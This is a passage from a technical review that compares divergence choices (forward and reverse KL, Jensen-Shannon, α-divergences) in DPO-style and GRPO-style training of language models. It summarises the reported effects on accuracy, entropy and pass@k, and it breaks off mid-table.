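Z is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and β log Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. DPO replaces the rewards with the policy's log ratios and adjusts the policy until it predicts the annotators' choices.

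Wang and colleagues extend this to other divergences in a method called f-DPO. The policy now maximizes E_π[r] − β E_ref[f(π/π_ref)], and its probabilities must sum to one and not be negative. A multiplier λ enforces the sum, and a multiplier a(y) ≥ 0 for each output keeps its probability from going negative. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r(y) = β f′( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + λ − a(y).

λ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. The term a(y) can differ between answers and would not cancel. However, the optimality conditions require a(y) to be zero whenever π(y) is positive, so a(y) causes trouble only if the optimal policy gives some answer zero probability.

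The derivative f′ must therefore be invertible and undefined at zero. For the divergences that qualify, f′(t) falls to minus infinity as t approaches zero. Raising an answer's probability slightly above zero then reduces the penalty at an unlimited rate, so the optimal policy gives some probability to every answer that has some under the reference model. Reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and the α-divergences with α between 0 and 1 all qualify, but total variation and chi-squared do not. The slope of chi-squared at zero is only −2, so a large enough difference in reward can push an answer's probability to exactly zero.

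For the divergences that qualify, the reward is β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives the f-DPO loss above. The table lists the term that each answer contributes, with t = π(y)/π_ref(y) and constants dropped. The third column shows how fast the term grows with the answer's log probability. The last column gives an example with β = 0.1, in which annotators prefer one answer 88% of the time and the policy leaves that answer's probability unchanged. It shows how many times less likely the policy must make the other answer to predict that 88% rate.

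| Divergence | Term in the loss | Growth rate | Required fall in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −β/t | β/t | 21 times |
| α-divergence | −β t^(−(1 − α)) / (1 − α) | β/t^(1 − α) | 121 times at α = 0.5; 59,049 times at α = 0.9 |
| Jensen-Shannon | β log( t/(1 + t) ) | β/(1 + t) | about 970 million times |
| Reverse KL | β log t | β | about 485 million times |

Under reverse KL, doubling the probability of a preferred answer always adds the same amount to that answer's term in the objective. Under forward KL, a doubling that starts at ten times the reference model's probability adds only a tenth as much as one that starts at the reference model's probability, so the policy gains little by concentrating further on an answer it already strongly favors.

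The last column shows that, at the same β, forward KL lets the policy fit the preference data while staying much closer to the reference model. Comparing divergences at a fixed β therefore partly compares light training with heavy training, and any variety that forward KL preserves may come from the lighter training. A fairer test would tune β separately for each divergence and compare variety at equal quality.

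### Reward and diversity under f-DPO

In their simplest experiment, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. They compared f-DPO with PPO, then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. With β at 0.1, f-DPO achieved higher reward than PPO for a given distance from the reference model, even though PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. Reverse KL produced the lowest entropy (a measure of randomness) and forward KL the highest, with Jensen-Shannon in between.

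They then trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic HH, a collection of human comparisons of assistant replies, and sampled 25 replies to each test prompt. In the table below, accuracy is how often the model picks the reply people preferred, so guessing would score about 50%. Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording between replies, so lower values mean more variety. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences. The α values follow the convention used here.

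| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.7 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.3 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Forward and reverse KL, the two extremes, match the textbook description, but forward KL's accuracy is only slightly better than guessing. Jensen-Shannon, often described as a compromise, gives almost the same results as reverse KL. This may be because their loss terms treat rejected answers similarly.

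Higher accuracy at ranking pairs also doesn't guarantee better replies. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions judged by GPT-4, the Jensen-Shannon model did better than the reverse KL model, even though the Jensen-Shannon model was slightly less accurate at ranking. It also beat the α-divergence model, which did slightly better than the forward KL model. These results give some support to Roitman's advice to start with reverse KL and move to Jensen-Shannon if the model is too conservative, but they suggest that using forward KL for creative tasks would reduce reply quality.

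A user can also change variety after training by adjusting the sampling temperature. Temperatures below 1 make likely tokens more likely, and temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 increased the reverse KL model's distinct-2 from 0.151 to 0.657, far more than switching to forward KL did. Wang and colleagues did not report quality at the higher temperature, so we can't tell which method loses less quality for the same gain in variety.

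They also measured calibration, which a later section covers. Film reviews and open-ended dialogue both allow many acceptable answers, so these experiments test only the half of the matching proposal that concerns such tasks.

### Fitting an explicit target with f-DPG

In f-DPG, Go and colleagues first write down a target distribution p and then use a divergence to fit the policy to it. They sample outputs from the policy and follow the gradient

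∇D_f(π‖p) = E_π[ f′( π(y)/p(y) ) ∇log π(y) ].

This has the form of an ordinary reinforcement learning update with −f′(π(y)/p(y)) as the reward. The divergence therefore determines how strongly training reacts to outputs that the policy produces too rarely or too often. The table gives this reward for two extreme cases, again dropping constants.

| Divergence | Policy produces the output 1,000 times too often | Policy produces it 1,000 times too rarely |
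|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Reverse KL | −6.9 | 6.9 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| Total variation | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Under forward KL, an output the policy neglects earns an enormous reward, but the policy samples such outputs so rarely that most batches contain none. When one does appear, it can dominate the update. Under reverse KL, the penalty on an overproduced output keeps growing as the target's probability for that output falls. Under Jensen-Shannon, neither the reward nor the penalty becomes so extreme.

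The researchers compared these four divergences on thirteen tasks, mostly with the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Some targets were the reference model with unacceptable outputs removed, some were the reward-tilted reference, and some required a particular average over many outputs, such as equal numbers of biographies with mostly female and mostly male pronouns.

On the positive sentiment task, with β at 0.1, reverse KL reached the highest alignment score but had low entropy and did poorly on the other three divergences from the target. The remaining methods reduced all four divergences, and Jensen-Shannon did best overall. In another set of tasks, the model had to include a given word. The words ranged from "amazing", which appeared in about one in a thousand of the original model's outputs, to "Wikileaks", which appeared in about eight in a million. Forward KL did worst on these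 tasks, even when the researchers measured the result in forward KL. They attribute this to its noisy updates, and larger batches reduced the problem without removing it.

The best divergence changed with the target. Reverse KL did best on the biographies, apparently with some loss of variety. Total variation did poorly when the starting model was already close to the target. Jensen-Shannon again converged better than forward KL when the goal was to make summaries by the language model T5 more factually consistent. On the tasks where Go and colleagues plotted alignment against diversity, no other method beat Jensen-Shannon on both, and they call it a reasonable default. On the sentiment task, the ranking stayed roughly the same as they increased the model from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

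They also tested the argument that the direction of a divergence matters only when the policy cannot represent its target, using a target that the policy could represent exactly. The policy trained with reverse KL still lost much of its entropy early in training, but then recovered and covered the rest of the target. The one trained with forward KL still lagged because of noise. With enough capacity, mode-seeking may therefore be a temporary stage of training, though a developer who stops early would end up with a narrower model.

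All thirteen tasks accept a huge number of texts. Some required words are rarer than others, but rarity affects how hard it is to find an acceptable output more than how many there are. The models are very small by current standards. A later section covers α-DPG, a newer method in the same line that applies the approach to theorem proving.

### Changing the fit to DPO's own target

f-DPO changes the penalty, and with it the optimal policy. *f-PO* instead keeps the optimal policy that DPO aims for and changes the measure of distance from it. For a pair of answers, the policy implies a probability s that the preferred answer wins:

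s = σ( β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ).

The training label makes this probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for mistakes. The loss is the f-divergence between these two predictions,

(1 − ε) f( s/(1 − ε) ) + ε f( (1 − s)/ε ).

With f(t) = −log t and ε close to zero, this loss is −log s, the ordinary DPO loss, so DPO is the forward KL member of the family. Setting f(t) = t log t gives the reverse KL member, an earlier method called EXO. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the argument for using reverse KL in EXO is that minimizing forward KL biases the approximation of the optimal policy.

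With paired data, the loss compares distributions that have only two outcomes, the preferred answer winning or losing. The choice of divergence can change how heavily the loss penalizes errors in predicting a comparison, but the divergence does not directly measure whether the policy covers every good answer to the prompt. Every loss in the family also has its minimum at the same point, s = 1 − ε. The textbook picture of a curve settling on one peak or spreading over several is therefore a poor guide to what f does here.

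The experiments in *f-PO* used Pythia-2.8B, with GPT-4 as the judge. The best setting was α = 0.9 on the scale used here, close to reverse KL. For each method, the table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model trained on preference pairs to those of the supervised starting model.

| | Anthropic HH dialogue | Reddit TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 57.0% |
| EXO | 73.0% | 83.0% |
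| f-PO | 80.5% | 84.0% |

When the researchers used reward model scores instead of plain preferences, DPO rose to 75.5% on dialogue and f-PO rose to 85.0%. Sampling 128 answers from the starting model and keeping the highest-scoring one did about as well as f-PO, at 86.0%.

The researchers then trained versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, replacing the pair score with the one from SimPO, a DPO variant that needs no reference model and adjusts for length. SimPO's loss is the forward KL member of this modified family, so comparing it with f-PO shows what tuning α adds. f-PO did better than SimPO on 16 of 20 measures from open-ended benchmarks, but often only slightly. For example, with the instruction-tuned Llama model, f-PO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.3%, compared with 44.7% for SimPO.

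They also ran six benchmarks made up mostly of questions with one right answer. f-PO beat SimPO on five of the six for Llama and on all six for Mistral. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the Llama model's score rose from 2.6 to 5.0. The same change helped a little on both kinds of task, with no sign that forward KL did better on open-ended prompts. But every benchmark scored the quality of single replies, so covering more answers could not have raised a model's score.

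### Penalty and fit in the same experiment

In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) compared f-DPO and f-PO with the same starting model and settings, including β. They again trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic HH, and GPT-4 judged the replies. The table also includes their own method, SBA.

| | Win rate against preferred replies | Win rate against starting model | Entropy |
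|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.5% | – | 3.51 |
| DPO | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.80 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 34.5% | 55.5% | 3.35 |
| f-DPO, α = 0.9 | 47.5% | 64.0% | 3.13 |
| f-DPO, Jensen-Shannon | 52.0% | 70.0% | 2.72 |
| f-DPO, chi-squared | 53.5% | 72.0% | 2.37 |
| f-PO, reverse KL | 49.5% | 70.5% | 2.32 |
| f-PO, α = 0.9 | 52.0% | 75.5% | 2.30 |
| f-PO, Jensen-Shannon | 54.5% | 76.0% | 2.53 |
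| SBA | 57.0% | 77.0% | 3.01 |

Of the trained models, the one with the forward KL penalty kept the most variety, but its win rate against the preferred replies was only one point above the starting model's. Much of the variety seems to have survived because training changed the model so little, as the β problem would lead us to expect. A smaller move away from reverse KL, to α = 0.9, looks more promising. It kept nearly all of DPO's win rate against the preferred replies and had clearly higher entropy, though its win rate against the starting model was 7.5 points lower.

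Changing the divergence used for the fit reduced variety, whereas changing the one used for the penalty increased it. DPO is already the forward KL member of the f-PO family, and every alternative Kim and colleagues tried had lower entropy. The advice to switch to forward KL is therefore useful for the penalty, but applying it to the fit would leave DPO unchanged.

Some earlier findings did not replicate. Jensen-Shannon in f-DPO had slightly lower entropy than reverse KL here, whereas Wang and colleagues found it slightly higher. f-PO's large lead over DPO was also smaller here. DPO won 71.5% of comparisons with the starting model, compared with 58.0% in *f-PO*, which trained on only the helpfulness part of the dataset. All the win rates are multiples of half a point, which would be consistent with about 200 test prompts. If so, the standard error is about 3.5 points, and many of the smaller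 gaps could be due to chance.

The effect on variety can even reverse between tasks. Kim and colleagues also trained GPT-J to summarize Reddit posts. On this task, f-PO with Jensen-Shannon divergence produced higher entropy than DPO (0.302 against 0.276), but in dialogue it produced lower entropy. Both tasks accept many answers, so the number of acceptable answers does not explain the reversal. The models and sampling temperatures also differed, so the task itself may not be the cause.

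SBA shows that a developer can gain variety without giving up quality within this family of losses. At DPO's optimum, the odds between two answers equal the reference model's odds times the annotators' preference odds raised to the power 1/β. Kim and colleagues train the policy to match this ratio directly, using a loss that keeps the same optimum but lets them choose how much weight to give pairs that the policy already ranks confidently. In dialogue, SBA beat DPO on both win rates and all three measures of variety. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a method from the same family reached a 55.9% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, against 48.2% for DPO and 53.7% for SimPO, but that test did not measure variety.

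### Divergences between better and worse answers

In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) sample a group of answers to each prompt and treat the above-average and below-average answers as samples from two distributions. Training estimates the divergence between these distributions while making the better answers more likely. The usual labels of mass-covering for "forward" and mode-seeking for "reverse" do not carry over, because the terms here do not describe how the policy relates to a reference or target.

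They tested six divergences on mathematics, using three training sets and Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Jensen-Shannon had the best average rank in four of the six combinations of model size and training set, once in a tie. The differences were often small. In one combination, all six divergences scored between 61.2% and 61.9% on MATH500, and GRPO scored 60.6%.

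The divergences ranked differently in safety training, where the model had to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. In the hybrid version of the method, which also trains on preference data, reverse KL had the highest combined score for safety and usefulness. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.3 with reverse KL and 56.8 with Jensen-Shannon. The best divergence differed between tasks with one correct final answer and tasks with many acceptable replies, but the two experiments had different base models, rewards and training data, and neither measured variety. For the mathematics tasks, the researchers sampled sixteen answers to each problem but used them only to estimate pass@1, so their results do not show whether any divergence improved coverage. They say they did not aim to find a universally best divergence.

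### H-DPO and coverage over repeated samples

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025) come closest to testing the matching proposal. They point out that reverse KL is not always mode-seeking. When they used it to fit a single bell curve to two nearby peaks, the curve spread over both. Their method, H-DPO, presented in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, lets developers make the objective more mode-seeking than reverse KL.

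Reverse KL is the cross-entropy between the policy and the reference model minus the policy's own entropy, H(π). H-DPO multiplies the entropy by a weight, written here as w to avoid confusion with the α-divergence. The optimal policy becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/w) exp( r(y)/(wβ) ).

This is DPO's optimal policy raised to the power 1/w and rescaled, so a weight below 1 sharpens it. In the earlier example of two correct answers, A and B, the ratio between them stays at 15 to 1 under DPO but rises to about 20 to 1 with w = 0.9. In the loss, the only change is to multiply the policy's log ratio by wβ instead of β.

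The researchers used H-DPO to train a model based on Mistral-7B with several values of the weight w. At a temperature of 1, lower weights gave less varied answers, with entropy falling from 1.32 under DPO to 1.11 at w = 0.9. Lower weights still gave better coverage on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as measured by pass@k with up to 200 samples per problem.

Part of the explanation is that pass@k depends on the probability of a correct answer as well as on variety. Suppose a problem has one correct answer and the model gives it 2% of the time. Fifty samples then have a 64% chance of including it. If training raises the 2% to 4%, that chance rises to 87%, even if the answers are less varied overall, because variety among wrong answers does not improve pass@k. Sharpening can also reduce coverage. If it lowers the 2% to 0.5%, the chance falls to 22%. The overall effect depends on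 which kind of problem is more common.

Sampling temperature explains the rest. For most values of k, the standard DPO model had its best coverage on GSM8K at a temperature of 0.5, because sampling at 1 produced too many errors. The model trained with w = 0.8 had its best results for large k at a temperature of 1. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, models trained with lower values of w had higher entropy than DPO at equal scores. An objective that makes a model's answers less varied at a given temperature can therefore make them more varied at the quality a user needs.

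Omura and colleagues also compared GSM8K with HumanEval, a programming test that accepts any program that passes its checks. On HumanEval, lower weights made almost no difference for large k, and a weight of 1.1 did better than DPO beyond 100 samples. They attribute the contrast to mathematics problems having one valid answer while programming tasks usually have several, which agrees with the matching proposal.

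However, this evidence is thin, because the two benchmarks differ in many ways besides the number of answers, and a GSM8K problem also has many acceptable written solutions. The best weight on HumanEval also depended on the number of attempts. With a single attempt, w = 0.95 scored 30.7% against DPO's 28.8%, but with more than 100 attempts, a weight above 1 was better. The set of valid programs was the same in both cases, so the number of acceptable answers cannot explain the change. The gains were also less consistent on the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, where lower weights reduced an already poor HumanEval score.

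They suggest tuning w by training a model with ordinary DPO and then varying the sampling temperature, which does not involve counting answers either. If results improve at temperatures below 1, they advise lowering w. If results get worse at those temperatures, a w above 1 may help.

Other researchers raise the weight to preserve variety. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) does this for programs that write software over many steps, aiming to keep several correct solutions available. A weight of 1.1 reduces the 15-to-1 ratio in the example to about 12 to 1, which no f-divergence penalty can do.

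But a weight above 1 favours rare outputs whether good or bad, so the reward has to keep the bad ones out. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) separates the entropy and cross-entropy terms in the same way and finds that a middle setting worked best. The policy lacked diversity when entropy had too little weight, and its answers began to get worse when entropy had too much.

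## Reasoning tasks scored right or wrong: which penalty works

Mathematics problems and database queries usually have one correct result, so the matching proposal implies using a mode-seeking divergence, such as reverse KL. Most experiments instead favor forward KL or Jensen-Shannon, which have generally matched reverse KL on accuracy and kept more of the model's earlier abilities. However, the main comparison changed other things besides the divergence, one ablation favors reverse KL, and many runs described as using reverse KL probably followed a forward KL gradient.

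### How a penalty enters GRPO

GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, scores them, and gives answer i an advantage of

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an answer with a negative advantage. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. If one answer in a group of sixteen is correct, its advantage is 3.9 and each wrong answer's is −0.26. If all sixteen are correct, every advantage is zero.

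Dividing by the standard deviation changes what GRPO maximizes. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of the success probability p. A small increase in p therefore counts about five times as much at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.5.

Standard GRPO also adds a penalty to the loss at each token, equal to β times an estimate of the KL between the policy and the reference model. A developer could instead subtract the penalty from the reward before computing the advantages, but this changes the group's mean and standard deviation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* tried this subtraction with three Qwen3 models, and training collapsed with all of them. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the penalty, raises the upper clipping limit and skips groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong.

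If the model always answers a prompt correctly, the reward on that prompt has no effect. Training on other prompts still changes the model's parameters, and without a penalty, nothing in the objective prevents those changes from reducing the model's ability to answer that prompt.

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which always rises with p. On a single problem, pass@1 and pass@k therefore move together. They can move apart in an average over several problems, as in this example with two:

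| | p on problem 1 | p on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 30% | 91% |
| After training | 95% | 0.5% | 48% | 54% |

This could happen if most training problems resemble the first one, so that training rewards a method that fails on the second. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou et al., 2025) reports that models trained with GRPO, DAPO or a reverse KL penalty solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before that training.

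A fall in pass@k is therefore evidence that the model has become worse at some problems. It is weak evidence of how many different correct answers the model gives to each one, because a model could lose four of its five methods for a problem and still solve it every time with the fifth.

### DPH-RL and its two losses

Li and colleagues propose Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL, or DPH-RL, which treats mastered and unmastered prompts differently:

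1. Before training, sample eight answers to each training prompt from the starting model.
2. Call the prompt mastered if enough of the answers are correct. The threshold was six of eight for Llama models and seven of eight for Qwen models.
3. Sample one more answer to each mastered prompt, and keep the prompt in the mastered set only if that answer is correct.
4. Train on the unmastered prompts with the usual clipped reinforcement learning loss and no penalty.
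5. At the same time, train on the mastered prompts with a divergence loss, multiplied by a weight η, that keeps the policy close to the starting model's stored answers.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SQL, the language for querying databases, this gave 2,248 mastered prompts and 6,710 unmastered ones.

The forward KL version, DPH-F, minimizes the average of −log π(y|x) over the stored answers. This is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct work. The Jensen-Shannon version, DPH-JS, minimizes the average of

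½ [ u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) ],

where u is the policy's probability for the stored answer divided by the starting model's. Neither version has to run the reference model during training, because the stored answers and their original probabilities are enough.

The forward KL loss raises a stored answer's log probability with a constant weight of 1. For Jensen-Shannon, the weight is −(u/2) log(2u/(u + 1)), where u is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. This weight is zero when the probability hasn't changed, peaks at about 0.12 when it has fallen to 30% of its original value, and shrinks toward zero as the probability does. Jensen-Shannon therefore doesn't push the policy to overlearn a stored answer, but it is poor at recovering one that the policy has almost lost. Li and colleagues set η to 0.2 for Jensen-Shannon and 0.01 for forward KL.

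DPH-F has a fixed target, unlike the forward KL penalty analyzed earlier. The target is the starting model's correct answers to prompts it has mastered. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reverse KL cannot be used with a target that contains only correct answers, because the divergence is infinite for any policy that ever makes a mistake.

### Results on SQL and mathematics

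Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Bird, a set of plain-language questions about databases. The model writes an SQL query and a program checks the result. They tested it on Bird, Spider (which has questions about other databases), and six sets of mathematics problems. In the table below, "greedy" is the accuracy of a single answer made by always choosing the most likely token. The last column averages pass@k over the mathematics sets, with k between 8 and 64. The α values follow this report's convention, which is the reverse of the paper's.

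| | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.8 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.5 | 60.8 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
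| DPH-RL, α = 0.2 | 60.5 | 70.4 | 75.8 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| DPH-F (forward KL) | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, the two KL directions are almost tied. Forward KL is 0.4 points ahead on greedy accuracy and 0.2 points behind on pass@16. The researchers trained each method three times and selected the model with the highest pass@16 on Bird itself, so gaps this small are weak evidence of a real difference. Every trained model scores below the starting model on Bird pass@16. Outside the training set, forward KL leads reverse KL by about five points on Spider pass@16 and by more than twelve on mathematics.

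But the reverse KL baseline applied both the reward and the penalty to all prompts instead of splitting the prompts, with DAPO's other settings. The comparison therefore changes the direction of the divergence, the prompts it acts on and the source of the answers all at once. A fair test of direction would apply reverse KL to the mastered prompts only.

The α runs come closest to this because they all use the split and the same η. From α = 0.8 to forward KL, pass@16 rises steadily on both SQL tests, while greedy accuracy on Bird barely changes. This supports mass-covering divergences, although part of the trend may come from stronger training. When a stored answer has a tenth of its original probability, the α = 0.8 loss increases that probability with a weight of about 0.3, compared with 1 under forward KL.

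In the α runs on mathematics, most of the gain from moving to forward KL comes from a small step away from reverse KL. The model trained with α = 0.8, close to reverse KL, scores 9.4 points above the reverse KL baseline, and forward KL adds only another 3.1. On pass@16 in the SQL tests, however, the α = 0.8 model does no better than the baseline.

Li and colleagues also varied how DPH-JS splits prompts between its two losses. When they applied both losses to every prompt, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6, above the starting model's, but greedy accuracy fell to 57.4, below GRPO's. When they applied the divergence only to the 692 prompts that the starting model had answered correctly eight times out of eight, the scores were 73.5 and 61.4. A developer can therefore trade accuracy for coverage by applying the same divergence to different prompts.

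When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the advantage of DPH-RL was smaller but still present:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, pass@k | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.0 | 55.1 | 22.3 | 65.4 |
| GRPO | 20.9 | 51.8 | 41.4 | 67.7 |
| Reverse KL | 20.1 | 49.6 | 40.6 | 68.0 |
| DPH-F | 21.3 | 54.4 | 41.4 | 70.4 |
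| DPH-JS | 22.1 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 70.7 |

The Qwen model's average pass@k did not fall, even with plain GRPO. The drops were mainly on AIME, a hard competition with only 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. In another SQL experiment, with the 32-billion-parameter OmniSQL, DPH-JS raised greedy accuracy on Bird from 65.0 to 70.5 and pass@16 from 79.8 to 81.9. The reported results for that model include no reverse KL run.

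Only one of Li and colleagues' experiments directly measures variety among correct solutions. They built a model that wrote SQL answers in five styles, trained it further, and then sampled 32 answers per question. With a reverse KL penalty, most answers were in a single style, while forward KL preserved several. If the styles are equally accurate, the training process must have caused this collapse, not the optimal policy, as in the task of generating a 1 or a 2.

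### Penalties that follow a different gradient

As Zhang and Ba showed, GRPO's usual penalty estimate averages to the reverse KL but has the gradient of forward KL. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain why. For a token drawn from the policy, let v = π_ref/π. The estimate, known as k3, is

v − 1 − log v.

Software differentiates this estimate to get a training update, but that ignores the fact that changing the policy also changes which tokens it samples. The derivative is (1 − v) ∇log π. Averaged over the policy's tokens, the first part vanishes and the second becomes −Σ π_ref ∇log π, which is the gradient of forward KL. (Tang and Munos use the names the other way round and call this one reverse KL.)

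At each token, the penalty compares the two distributions as forward KL does, but only after text the policy itself has written, so for whole texts it is not quite forward KL either. If the policy no longer begins a solution by factoring, the penalty never applies to the later steps of that method. DPH-F avoids this limitation by training on complete stored solutions.

Li and colleagues write that their reverse KL baseline follows the standard GRPO implementation. If it used k3 in the loss, both runs pulled the policy towards the reference in a forward KL manner, which might be why they nearly tie on Bird. Their different results on Spider and mathematics would then come more from the split and the stored solutions than from the direction of the KL penalty.

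Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four ways of implementing a reverse KL penalty by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics. They used k3 and the simpler estimate k1 (log(π/π_ref)). The third column shows what each version penalizes on average, worked out for a single token.

| Estimate | Place | What the gradient penalizes | Training |
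|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Nothing | Unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | Forward KL | Stable |

The third version pushes the policy to increase its forward KL from the reference, which may explain the collapse. Shah and colleagues found that the version with the correct reverse KL gradient produced better models than the biased versions on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Since one of the biased versions is the accidental forward KL penalty, this is some evidence for reverse KL on tasks with one correct answer. The comparison measured average accuracy, so it doesn't show which penalty preserved more coverage.

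The stable run with k1 in the reward seems to conflict with the collapses in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. The results may differ because Shah and colleagues used RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others but does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

### Two ablations with opposite results

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* contains the clearest result in favor of reverse KL. Its method, FRPO, gives each token a penalty that includes the KL terms of all later tokens, because an early token influences everything that follows. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with forward and reverse KL and measured pass@16. They also tried a version, labelled "centered" here, that subtracts an average penalty so that the corrections can be positive or negative.

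| | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 84.8 | 32.2 | 11.8 | 79.2 | 58.6 | 48.0 |
| Forward KL | 75.6 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 70.6 | 53.1 | 46.4 |
| Reverse KL, centered | 68.3 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 76.4 | 54.1 | 47.8 |
| Forward KL, centered | 75.2 | 20.7 | 10.5 | 72.7 | 52.5 | 46.9 |

Without centering, reverse KL beats forward KL on five of the six tests, even though pass@16 measures coverage. With centering, it wins on four, mostly by small margins, and loses on MATH500. Centering alone lowered reverse KL's MATH500 score by 16.5 points, more than the gap between the two directions. Implementation also made a large difference for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. With that model, FRPO scored 63.9% on AIME24, while GRPO with its usual penalty in the loss scored 51.3%.

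In this ablation, the penalty covered every output, including the starting model's mistakes, and a forward KL penalty should do badly in that case. DPH-F avoids this problem by storing only correct answers. The two results are therefore compatible, and both suggest that errors in the distribution being matched matter more than the number of correct answers.

In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking with Qwen3-14B-Base. They observed that GRPO gradually stops the model from using words such as "wait" and "perhaps" when it assigns them a low probability, although such words often begin a new line of reasoning. A general bonus for randomness made irrelevant words more likely and reduced average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 57.4% to 50.4%.

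The Lp-Reg method builds a target from the policy itself by removing tokens whose probability is less than 2% of the most likely token's and rescaling the rest. The penalty applies only to sampled tokens that are among the least likely 1% in the batch, survive the filter and belong to an answer with a negative advantage. With forward KL to this target, average accuracy reached 60.2%. Reverse KL did clearly worse in an ablation. The researchers attribute this to reverse KL forcing the policy to imitate a target that is only a rough guide.

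A simpler reason may be that the filter sets some of the target's probabilities to zero. If the tokens that survive the filter have a total probability of S, the forward KL from the target to the policy is −log S, which is only 0.03 nats when S is 0.97. The reverse KL is infinite, because the policy still gives some probability to tokens that the target excludes. A program has to approximate or cap it, and the result may depend on how. This ablation therefore shows that forward KL works better with a target containing zeros. It is much weaker evidence about penalties towards a reference model, which normally gives every token some probability.

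### Separating correctness from variety

A KL penalty discourages the policy from changing how often it is correct as well as from changing which correct answers it gives. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two. Let Z be the policy's probability of being correct and Z_ref the reference model's, and let + and − mark the distributions among correct and incorrect answers. Then forward KL is

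KL(π_ref‖π) = KL(Z_ref‖Z) + Z_ref KL(π_ref⁺‖π⁺) + (1 − Z_ref) KL(π_ref⁻‖π⁻).

The first term compares the two distributions' probabilities of a correct answer. Reverse KL splits in the same way, but the policy is on the left of each divergence and the weights are Z and 1 − Z.

In the earlier example, the reference model gives correct answers A and B 30% and 2% of the time and is wrong 68% of the time. Suppose training changes these figures to 89%, 1% and 10%, leaving the proportions among wrong answers as they were. B has gone from one in sixteen correct answers to one in ninety. The penalties, in nats, are:

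| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
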